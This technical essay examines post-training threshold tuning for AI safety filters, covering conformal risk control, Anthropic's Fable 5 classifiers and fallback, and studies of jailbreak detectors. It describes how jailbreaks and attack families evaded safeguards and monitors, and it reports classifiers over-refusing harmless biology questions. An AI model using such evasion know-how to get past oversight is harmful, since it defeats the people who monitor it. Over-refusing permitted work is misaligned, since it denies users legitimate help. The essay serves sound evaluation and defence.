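In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues showed that correcting a model after training can do far worse than training it with the goal in mind. In their counterexample, an outcome Y, such as repaying a loan, happens half the time. Group membership A matches Y with probability 1 − ε, and a feature X matches Y with probability 1 − 2ε. A and X are independent once Y is fixed.

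With ε = 0.01, A predicts the correct label 99% of the time and X does so 98% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use A and ignore X. Its labels then match group membership, so the only way to equalise the error rates afterwards is to ignore those labels and guess, which is wrong half the time. A classifier that used X would have the same error rates in both groups and be wrong only 2% of the time.

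The counterexample depends on what the first stage passes on. The table shows the result when the first stage passes on the true probabilities instead of labels, and the second stage uses a threshold of 0.8 for the group with A = 1 and 0.2 for the group with A = 0.

| A | X | Probability that Y = 1 | Most accurate label | Label with group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9998 | 1 | 1 |
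| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is identical to X, so the group thresholds recover the best fair classifier. The probabilities still contained the information from X that was missing from the labels. The two results are therefore compatible. Hardt and colleagues' theorem applies when the score is close to the true probability given all the available evidence, while Woodworth and colleagues' first counterexample applies when training rewards only correct labels.

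Producing probabilities is not always enough. In Woodworth and colleagues' other counterexample, the model can use only a limited number of features, so it keeps A and drops X even when trained to predict probabilities. With ε = 0.01, the corrected model has a squared error of 0.25, no better than chance, while the best fair model of the same type has an error of at most about 0.02. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of such cases in their data and suggested that the best methods for tabular data may already produce scores close to the true probabilities.

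For a chatbot's filter, it matters whether the score retains the evidence that separates harmful from harmless text. Karne's Qwen3Guard result gives reason to doubt that it does. Retraining recovered many requests that a looser threshold did not, which looks more like Woodworth and colleagues' case than like the census data. A small probe might have the same problem if it can use only part of what the language model has computed.

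Woodworth and colleagues objected to relying on late correction alone, but they still used it. Their procedure splits the data in two, trains the model on one half under an approximate fairness condition, and then corrects it using the other half. The procedure makes nearly the best possible use of limited data, though they also proved that the training step is computationally intractable in general.

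### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The cost rule needs good probabilities. Conformal risk control, a method for adjusting one setting of a finished model, does not. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, designed it to keep an average loss below a chosen ceiling whatever the quality of the model. A developer could use it to limit a filter's misses as follows:

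1. Choose a ceiling α for the share of harmful requests that the filter may miss.
2. Collect n harmful requests that played no part in training, and score them.
3. Start with a threshold low enough to flag everything, and raise it as far as possible while (misses + 1) / (n + 1) stays at or below α.

The general rule is to choose the least cautious setting for which

n/(n + 1) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

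where B is the largest possible loss on one example. A miss counts as a loss of 1, so B = 1 here.

For example, a developer might have a ceiling of 10% and 20 harmful requests, the lowest three of which score 0.22, 0.61 and 0.68. At a threshold of 0.61, the filter misses one, and (1 + 1) / 21 is 9.5%. At any higher threshold, it would miss at least two, and (2 + 1) / 21 is 14.3%, so she chooses 0.61. Without the added 1, she would have allowed two misses out of 20 and raised the threshold to 0.68.

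The added 1 stands for the next harmful request, which the method counts as a miss in advance. The proof assumes that the 20 old requests and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every order of arrival is equally likely. The new request is then equally likely to be any of the 21. If the filter misses at most two of the 21, the chance that the new one is among them is at most 2/21.

The method needs a minimum number of harmful requests. With eight and no misses, (0 + 1) / 9 is 11%, so no threshold meets the 10% ceiling and the method falls back on flagging everything. A 1% ceiling requires at least 99 harmful requests.

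The guarantee also holds only on average, over both the calibration data and the new example (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a ceiling of 10% on the share of each polyp that it missed. They ran 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. The average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. A company that calibrates its filter once is in the position of a single split, so its filter could also exceed the ceiling.

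The method also requires that the loss never rise as the system becomes more cautious. Misses meet this condition because lowering the threshold can't cause more of them, but the total cost of misses and false alarms doesn't, because lowering the threshold causes more false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the guarantee can fail completely without this condition, and proposed replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) discusses this repair and another that works on the average loss, with a guarantee that holds only in the limit of unlimited data. Neither is much use for total cost, because the most cautious setting flags every harmless request. Conformal risk control can therefore limit misses, but it can't balance them against false alarms as the cost rule does.

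### Whether the guarantee is a strength or a form of masking

The guarantee holds even for a very poor classifier. One that assigns scores at random can keep its miss rate below 10% by flagging about 90% of all inputs. The guarantee is useful to a developer who has to deploy the model she has, because she can limit misses without trusting the model.

The same property makes the miss rate useless as a measure of quality. Angelopoulos and colleagues also proved that, for continuous scores, the expected miss rate is no more than 2/(n + 1) below the ceiling. With 1,000 harmful requests and a ceiling of 10%, every classifier ends up with an expected miss rate between 9.8% and 10%. A better classifier does not miss less under this method. It flags fewer harmless requests, as in the earlier bell-curve examples:

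| Classifier | Expected miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| d = 4 | about 10% | 0.3% |
| d = 3 | about 10% | 4.3% |
| d = 2 | about 10% | 24% |
| Random scores | about 10% | 90% |

A company that published only the guarantee would hide the difference between these classifiers. Whether the extra flags lead to a repair depends partly on whom they harm. In Hardt and colleagues' example, the lender loses profit. When a chatbot blocks harmless questions, it harms users such as the nurse first, and the company is affected only if they complain or leave.

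The guarantee covers the average harmful request, so the earlier classifier with one weak category would still meet a 5% ceiling overall. A developer can extend the guarantee to every category she has listed by applying the rule to each one separately and using the lowest resulting threshold. The earlier classifier would then have a very high false-positive rate, which would make its fault hard to overlook.

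New kinds of traffic weaken the guarantee quickly. Angelopoulos and colleagues gave a bound based on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The ceiling rises by B times the sum of the distances between each calibration example and the new one. If each distance is 0.01, a 10% ceiling becomes 30% with 20 calibration examples. With 1,000, it exceeds 100% and no longer limits the miss rate. The true miss rate may still be much lower than the bound.

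Angelopoulos and colleagues also described ways to prepare for some changes, but the developer must know about the change beforehand. If she knows how the traffic will differ, she can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. If she can list the disguises an attacker might use, she can count a request as missed if any of them gets it past the filter.

### A certified threshold in practice

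In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) used a different statistical guarantee to set thresholds for an image classifier with 92.9% accuracy. The system accepts a prediction if its score for likely error is low enough, and otherwise passes the image to a person or a slower model. One score was entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the possible answers. Another was the distance between the classifier's internal representation of the image and the average for the predicted class. He also tried combining these two scores with the classifier's confidence in its top answer.

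For each candidate threshold, he counted the errors among the accepted calibration images and calculated a Clopper–Pearson bound, an upper limit on the true error rate. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so he made the bounds strict enough that all 315, one for each combination of score, threshold and calibration size, would hold at once with 95% confidence. Entropy, for example, accepted 846 of 1,000 calibration images with 15 errors, an error rate of 1.8%. The bound was 4.03%, which met the target of 5%. Of the thresholds that met the target, he chose the one that accepted the most images.

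| Score | AUROC for finding errors | Test images accepted, 250 calibration images | Test images accepted, 1,000 calibration images | Errors among those accepted, 1,000 calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.923 | 71% | 85% | 2.05% |
| All three signals | 0.881 | Not certified | 81% | 2.21% |
| Distance | 0.822 | Not certified | 62% | 1.65% |

Distance was the worst of these scores at finding errors, yet it had the lowest error rate among accepted images, so anyone who compared only the certified systems' error rates would have picked it as the best. Its weakness showed up in the share of images that the system had to reject. With 250 calibration images, the procedure did not certify any threshold for distance or for the three-signal score, which would have alerted a developer to a problem. With 1,000 images, both passed, because the extra data made the guarantee easier to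 obtain without improving either score.

The certificate covered all image classes together, although the classifier recognised 97.1% of cars and only 83.7% of cats. It also assumed that future images would come from the same source. Gogulapati trained a single classifier and, despite the system's name, did not test any shift in the data. He did show that the choice of target matters a great deal. With a 10% error target, entropy accepted 94.0% of test images and the three-signal score accepted 93.8%. The classifier's overall error rate was only 7.1%, so it could have met that target on the test images without rejecting any. A developer with so loose a target would have had little reason to find out which score was better.

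## The view that only the deployed system counts

Gogulapati's system was more reliable than the image classifier inside it because it passed on the images the classifier was likely to get wrong. People who think only the deployed system counts would be content with that. In their view, a developer may use a strict threshold to make up for a classifier that is not good enough yet, as long as she says so and the whole system is safe.

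This view directly answers the worry that late tuning hides faults. If a filter misses riddles about poisons but the language model behind it refuses to answer them, the miss harms nobody. But the answer holds only if the layers fail on different requests and somebody has measured the whole system. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is a good case for checking both conditions, because the company openly used strict classifiers to release the model sooner.

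### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means combining several protections, none of which is perfect alone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists that model's main protections. Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, classifiers block requests and answers during the conversation, and the company looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

Layers protect less when their errors are correlated, as systems A and B showed. Errors can be correlated because the layers share a blind spot, such as the reliance on explicit wording that Karne found.

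Another cause is the order in which the layers run. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable 5's cyber safeguards use the two-stage design described earlier, with a probe in front of a larger classifier. The larger classifier can correct the probe's false alarms, but it never receives the harmful exchanges that the probe misses. If the probe flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the larger classifier confirms 95% of those, the pair detects about 93%, less than the probe alone. If either could block by itself and their errors were independent, they would detect 99.9%. The serial design's benefit is that it blocks fewer harmless exchanges. If the probe flags 10% of them and the larger classifier confirms 2% of those, only 0.2% are blocked.

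Long tasks make up for some of this, because the probe gets another chance at every step. Anthropic ran Fable 5's cyber safeguards on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build working exploits for known browser flaws. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average.

Layers can also fail together when one switch controls them all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a case, drawing on a risk report that Anthropic published in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. A flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

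Anthropic later had one of its models screen every message that people sent on those platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming (authorised attempts to make a model misbehave). Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company also concluded that other similar gaps were now more likely. Testing the classifiers on sample prompts could not have predicted this failure, because the content of the messages did not cause it.

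### The safety margin and the fallback

Anthropic pictures requests on a line from clearly harmless, through ambiguous, to clearly harmful. Its cyber classifiers should block the ambiguous and harmful ones. They also block a band of requests on the harmless side, called the safety margin, even though the company knows these are probably benign.

The margin leaves room for error. Suppose harmful requests score 0.80 or higher, and some disguise lowers any score by 0.30. A disguised request that scores 0.50 would get past a threshold of 0.70 but not one of 0.40. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only the margin or slightly beyond, narrow if it unlocks some specific harmful behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. A wider margin should turn some narrow jailbreaks into minor ones, but it does little about the riddles from the earlier example, which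 already score like ordinary conversation.

A fallback makes a wide margin less disruptive for users. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker model comes from the company's Opus line, and the app notifies the user of the switch. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. According to Anthropic's help page, switching back may trigger the same block again because the original request is still in the conversation. Opus also has its own safeguards and may block the request.

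A fallback to a weaker model can lower the threshold given by Elkan's cost rule. In the earlier example, where a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold was 1%. Suppose an answer from the weaker model is only a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal. The threshold becomes 0.2 / (0.2 + 99), or about 0.2%, so it is reasonable to flag a request with a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful. This assumes that the weaker model's answer is safe even when the request was dangerous. Anthropic's reason for thinking so is that the Opus models lack Fable 5's most dangerous abilities.

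The saving is smaller for software developers. Anthropic's programming interface returns a refusal unless the developer has set up a fallback, and in some categories, including biology, the company charges even for requests that it blocks before producing any output.

### Launch on 9 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, on the same day. It gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted cyber defenders. It released Fable 5 to everybody, behind new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier language models, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable's answers. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8.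 It wrote in the system card that it had prioritized robustness and coverage and would work on precision after the launch.

Anthropic published test results on how hard the cyber safeguards were to get past. An automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7. In a public bug bounty, people made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. Two succeeded on a single task each, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had more success. It found a jailbreak that worked for single questions within hours, and about two days later it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably complete long tasks.

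These are tests of the whole system, as this view requires. But without a false-positive rate, they can't show how well the classifier distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

According to the launch announcement, the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. That figure covers all sessions, most of which have nothing to do with biology or hacking, so it is not the false-positive rate for harmless questions on those subjects. If 4% of sessions involved a harmless biology question and the classifier blocked every one, the overall figure could still be below 5%.

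The system card reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless test prompts through the programming interface, and 0.49% with the instructions used in Anthropic's chat app. These prompts covered sixteen areas of the company's general usage policy and were not aimed specifically at the new classifiers' topics. Model switching was active in the test, so a prompt that Opus answered presumably did not count as a refusal. The card's sections on over-refusal and cyber safeguards give no false-positive rate for the new classifiers.

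Users soon noticed the strict boundary. On 10 June, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) described customers' complaints that the model would not answer harmless prompts. An unsigned and undated test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, measured the problem using 120 multiple-choice exam questions, fifteen from each of eight subjects.

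| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| School mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes. The test ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and each block returned an error instead of an answer from Opus, so a user in the same position would have had no fallback.

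The classifier blocked more questions about school biology than about virology, which suggests that it was reacting to the subject rather than to danger. This evidence is weak, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the true rates were equal. The test also included no harmful questions, even in virology, so it can't show whether harmful ones would have scored higher. It does show that the boundary was very strict in biology, as Anthropic had said it would be.

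One safeguard, the protection against frontier model development, was not open in this way at launch, because users could not see when it had triggered. After researchers and other users objected, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June, the system card described it as switching to an Opus model, like the other safeguards. This episode is a bigger problem for the view than the biology blocks, because a user who doesn't know that a safeguard has triggered can't report it as a mistake.

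### Suspension on 12 June and return on 1 July

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to both models, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached borderline behaviour, not the abilities that made Fable 5 dangerous.

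If that is right, the classifier failed without making the deployed system much more dangerous, as defenders of the view would hope. But the account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. The case also shows that people can disagree about whether a system is safe even when they agree about what it did.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to settle such disagreements and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things.

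The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a newly trained cyber classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases and flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic's figures do not show whether the new classifier was better or only stricter. The company did more than move a threshold, because it trained the classifier to recognise the reported behaviour. But a lower threshold would also have caught more of the reported technique and blocked more harmless code. The 99% figure covers one technique, which the developers already knew about when they trained the classifier. They did not give the corresponding figure for the old classifier, the size of the increase in false positives, or a detection rate for cyber misuse in general. Anthropic added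 that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This outside opinion is useful, but it includes no numbers for comparing the two.

### The biology classifier of 7 August

Five weeks later, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. In the company's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework would now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to an Opus model, which by then was Opus 5.

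Anthropic described this as two changes at once. The retrained classifier had become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones (those that could serve either medicine or weapons), and the boundary had moved so that more harmless questions got through. Only the first is an improvement in the classifier. An outsider would need the detection rates before and after the change to find out how much each contributed, but Anthropic gave neither in the text of its announcement. It said only that it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

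In the bell-curve example from earlier, suppose the launch classifier had d = 2 and flagged 95% of harmless biology questions. If nearly all biology questions are harmless, 85% fewer fallbacks means flagging about 14% of the harmless ones. The developer could reach that rate by raising the threshold on the old classifier or by training a better one with d = 4, so the drop in fallbacks alone doesn't show whether the classifier improved.

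| Classifier | Threshold | Harmless biology questions flagged | Harmful requests detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch version, d = 2 | −1.645 | 95% | 99.99% |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 1.07 | 14% | 82% |
| Better classifier, d = 4 | 1.07 | 14% | 99.8% |

Users would notice the same improvement whether a company raised the old classifier's threshold or switched to the better classifier. But out of 1,000 harmful requests, the old classifier with a higher threshold would miss about 176, and the better one about 2. The company could say that either one still generally triggers.

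These numbers are invented, and Anthropic is unlikely to have changed only the threshold. The work it described included new rules and training data, which a threshold change would not have needed. But this only shows that the company tried to build a better classifier. Rerunning the test of 120 exam questions would show how far false positives had fallen, but it would not measure detection.

The rewritten rules include detailed exemptions for harmless uses, so some requests that the old classifier was supposed to block may no longer count as ones to block. If Anthropic measured each classifier against its own rules, both could score 99% even if the new one let through requests that the old one stopped. A fair comparison would run both classifiers on the same set of harmful requests.

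There is a case for keeping some of this private. Detection rates for each kind of biological threat would show attackers where to look, and outsiders can't easily build their own test from real weapons questions. A single overall rate would reveal much less. A government institute could also hold the test set and publish only the two results.

### Whether a declared margin removes the pressure to repair

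A critic could object that the safety margin lets a company keep using a poor classifier indefinitely. Once the system is safe enough to release, the remaining errors affect a minority of users, who mostly still get an answer from Opus. Unlike the lender in Hardt and colleagues' example, the company may lose little from these errors, especially when more than 95% of its sessions have no fallback.

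Fable 5's record is evidence against the strong form of this objection. Anthropic announced the new biology classifier 59 days after the launch, and the model had been unavailable for almost three weeks of that time. For cybersecurity, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before the launch. It also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Everyone would have gone without the model during that time, including the many people who never ask about biology.

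In cybersecurity, by contrast, the classifier that Anthropic trained in June made false positives worse, and the company promised to refine it. In September, the company still told users on its help page to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity tasks. It listed biology, distillation and frontier model development as the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, again without giving the rates. The company had narrowed another margin within nine weeks, but the cybersecurity margin was still wide after three months.

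The biology repair also came from user complaints, which push a company to block less. Users see a notice when a classifier blocks them, and they complain. Nobody gets a notice when it misses a harmful request, and the person who sent the request has no reason to report it. A company can satisfy the complaints by moving the boundary without improving the classifier. Pressure to catch more has to come from people who look for misses, as Amazon's researchers did, or from the company's own monitoring.

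Anthropic has published one result from such monitoring. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and said that it had found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos in these cases, which all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. If only the deployed system counts, this kind of evidence matters most, and it favours Anthropic's approach, but it is limited. Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those nine months, and criminals may have preferred cheaper models with fewer safeguards. The finding also depends on the company's ability to notice misuse, and the contractor platforms had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

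On 1 September, Anthropic released the model's successor in the same two forms, and the company's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again describes extra safeguards on the public version. If Anthropic releases each new model behind a wide margin, biologists and security researchers will keep getting the weaker model unless the company narrows that margin before the next one arrives.

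## Which faults a threshold can repair and which it only covers

Whether a company can narrow a safety margin by moving the threshold alone depends on what is wrong with the classifier's scores. The scores may all shift together, or they may bunch at the two ends of the scale. The classifier may rank harmful requests below harmless ones, either in general or in one category. It may also be almost certain of a wrong answer.

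### Scores that shift together

Suppose a filter scores every Spanish request 0.10 higher than the same request in English. With a threshold of 0.80, set on English text, it blocks a harmless Spanish request that scores 0.85 and would have scored 0.75 in English. A threshold of 0.90 for Spanish fixes this completely. Each Spanish request then gets the same decision as its English equivalent, and nobody has to retrain anything. (An update to the underlying model can shift scores in the same way.)

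*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found something close to this in a probe that detects whether a language model is complying with a request. The study fitted the probe and its threshold in each of 20 domains, then tested them in every other domain, for 380 combinations. The probe's ranking carried over well, with an AUROC of at least 0.79 in every combination. But a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate in its original domain gave a rate of 7% in the median case elsewhere and 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile. The remedy was to set the threshold again for each domain, which requires the system to identify the domain.

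*CorrectGuard* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that estimate whether a guardrail's decision was right. On unfamiliar datasets, these models still ranked right decisions above wrong ones, but even the best-calibrated model's average confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

But a developer can't assume that the ranking stays the same on data from a new source. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) moved language models that grade other models' answers from one kind of task to another. Their AUROC changed by 0.117 on average, and by more than 0.25 in a tenth of cases. A new threshold can't undo a change like that, so the developer needs labelled examples from the new source to find out whether the ranking has changed.

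### A threshold set on the wrong traffic

In the Spanish example, harmful and harmless scores rose together. Tehabsim and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the harmless traffic changes but the attacks stay the same.

They tested four detectors that look inside a language model for signs of an attack:

- MTK compares a request with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful, at successive layers of the model. It gives a high score to any pattern of similarities that is unusual for harmless requests.
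- GradSafe compares gradients, the changes to the weights that training on a request would cause, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- The fourth is a simple probe trained on MTK's reference prompts.

A fifth detector, added for comparison, measures only how unusual the wording is. All five were tested on four older open models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B) against twelve families of published attack prompts.

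They set each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then measured the rate on ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users. MTK's rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%. The small number of calibration prompts doesn't explain the increase, since chance alone could have taken the rate only to about 9%. On WildChat, the other collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model went over 5%. Removing prompts with obvious signs of an attack made little difference. The rate rose because MTK scored real users' prompts higher than Dolly's.

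Next, they set the thresholds again, on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, and tested them on 500 others. The table shows the results for MTK. The last two columns cover a single attack family, SAA.

| Model | False-positive rate, Dolly threshold | False-positive rate, ToxicChat threshold | Average detection, twelve families | AUROC, SAA | Detection, SAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57% | 0.942 | 11.4% |
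| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74% | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 61% | 0.981 | 100% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55% | 0.850 | 2.6% |

The new thresholds brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%. They also lowered detection. On Llama-3, the average fell from 93% to 74%. The old thresholds had reached 93% only by flagging more than twice as many real users as the developer intended. Correcting the false-positive rate therefore exposed misses that the old thresholds had hidden.

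### How a high AUROC can go with almost no detection

On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for the SAA family but detected only one in 500 of its prompts. Both can be true if the attacks score higher than most harmless requests but still fall below the threshold. For example, if 1,000 harmless requests are ranked from highest score to lowest, a 5% false-positive budget puts the threshold at the 50th request. If every attack in the family scored just below the 82nd harmless request, each would outrank the remaining 918, giving an AUROC of 0.918. But every attack would also be below the threshold, so the filter would detect none of them.

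Real scores are more spread out than that. But if they had followed the bell curves in the earlier examples, the same AUROC would have meant a detection rate of about 55% at MTK's actual false-positive rate of 3.2%. The attacks must therefore have been clustered below the threshold.

The scores are closely packed on Llama-2 too. When the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection of the SAA family rose from 11.4% to 100%. A company could catch the whole family by blocking another 22 out of every 1,000 harmless requests. If it can accept blocking those extra requests, changing the threshold repairs the fault. With false positives limited to 1%, MTK detected none of the family on Llama-2.

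Tehabsim and colleagues classify both of these MTK cases as operating-point failures and HiddenDetect's result on Llama-3 as a ranking failure. HiddenDetect's AUROC for the same family was 0.090, so an attack scored higher than a harmless prompt in only 9% of pairs. To catch a typical attack in that family, the developer would have to flag roughly nine-tenths of harmless traffic.

The distinction is useful for finding the cause of a miss, but less useful for judging whether lowering the threshold would flag too many harmless prompts. On Llama-3, MTK ranked the SAA family above most harmless prompts but below the few that a 5% budget allows it to flag. The ranking therefore failed in the part that matters to a company that has to stay within that budget. The problem gets worse as budgets get tighter. At 1%, none of the four detectors averaged more than 42% detection on any model, although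 their average AUROC was as high as 0.962.

### A ranking of the wrong thing

A score can also rank requests well by one standard but badly by the one that matters. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a score computed from the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B before the model answers. The score separated harmful requests from harmless ones well, with an AUROC of 0.803 even when both took the form of an attack.

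Llama gave harmful answers to 27 of the 100 harmful requests in attack form. A filter most needed to stop those 27, but the score usually ranked them below the other 73. Its AUROC for separating successful attacks from failed ones was 0.220.

| False-positive rate | Failed attacks stopped, out of 73 | Successful attacks stopped, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 31 | 4 |
| 11.1% | 59 | 8 |

Lowering the threshold nearly doubled the number of harmless requests blocked and stopped only four more attacks that would have succeeded. Detection across all 100 attacks rose from 35% to 67%, but most of that rise came from attacks that the model already resisted. Karne found the same problem in seven other monitors, but here the score's ranking was mostly backwards.

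Luo and colleagues then trained a new classifier on the same kind of internal signals to predict which attacks would succeed. Its AUROC was 0.930 on the attack prompts but only 0.725 on a different collection. The signals already contained the information, but the old score had been trained to measure something else. The exact rates are uncertain because only 27 attacks succeeded, but the reversal also appeared in other models and with a second judge of what counted as harmful.

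### One category missed

A filter can rank most attacks well and still miss one kind almost entirely, as in the earlier bell-curve example. Tehabsim and colleagues found this was common. Of their 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model, 11 detected less than 20% of at least one sizeable attack family at a 5% budget, even though the AUROC for that family was at least 0.85. Nine combinations still had such a gap when the SAA family was excluded, so that family was not the only cause.

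Repairing the gap required changing the scores. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful prompts in MTK's reference set with prompts in the style of the SAA family, then reset the threshold at 5%. Each figure in the next table is an average over three reference sets, so the starting points differ from those above.

| Model | SAA detection before | SAA detection after | Other eleven families before | Other eleven families after |
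|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4% | 71% | 61% | 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Mistral | 44% | 32% | 47% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 1% | 100% | 56% | 49% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the change led to detection of the whole family but made detection of the others worse. On Mistral, it made all detection worse. Replacing the same number of prompts with ordinary harmful ones hardly changed SAA detection on Llama-3 and Vicuna, so the style of the new prompts had caused the earlier improvement.

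An average can hide losses in most families. On Llama-3, average detection over all twelve families rose from 72% to 75% because the gain in one family outweighed a drop of nearly six percentage points in the other eleven.

Adding a second detector may be a better repair. The detector that measured unusual wording caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, with a false-positive rate of about 1% or less. It did badly on most other families, so its average was low. But two detectors produce two sets of false alarms, and the developer has to keep the combined total within one limit.

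The choice of reference prompts can also make a detector look better than it is. Redrawing only the reference set moved Mistral's detection of the SAA family anywhere between 0% and 100%, while the overall AUROC changed little. MTK comes with a recommended random seed for each model. Tehabsim and colleagues ranked about 50 seeds per model by average AUROC, and the recommended seed came first for three models and second for the fourth. They did not infer why those seeds were chosen, but a developer who picks the best of 50 seeds is still tuning late, even if the threshold stays the same.

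The study's attackers used published prompts and did not adapt to the detectors, which probably makes the results look better than they would in practice. Some detectors were adaptations of the original versions. The detection rates also count attack prompts, not prevented harm. When people checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labeled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of being usable for harm.

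### Scores bunched at the extremes

A threshold can only separate requests that have different scores. Suppose a filter gives a score of 1 to 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and 0 to everything else. The developer can flag all the requests that score 1, or none of them. If she can flag at most 1% of harmless requests, the only threshold that meets this limit flags nothing. She could instead flag a random fifth of the requests that score 1, which meets the limit but detects only 16% of harmful requests.

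Rescaling the scores doesn't help. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which sets thresholds for an email classifier, notes that tied scores stay tied after any change that keeps scores in order.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports nearly this situation in a text and image guardrail that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The guardrail's scores were at zero or one 99.8% of the time. At a 1% false-positive rate, it kept only about a tenth of its usual detection rate.

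Na compared it with his own guardrail, ResponseGuard, which gives a score in a single step without written reasoning. At their usual settings, the two judged answers about equally well. ResponseGuard scored 77.3 and the reasoning guardrail 76.6 on F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. They differed in the scores between the extremes. ResponseGuard's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average. When the half of cases where its confidence was lowest were handed off, its error rate on the rest was 5.5%, down from 17.2%.

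These figures show that ResponseGuard leaves more room to move a threshold, but not how well it would perform at 1%, since good calibration doesn't guarantee good detection at that level. Na tested one reasoning guardrail on one family of benchmarks, and he had a stake in the result.

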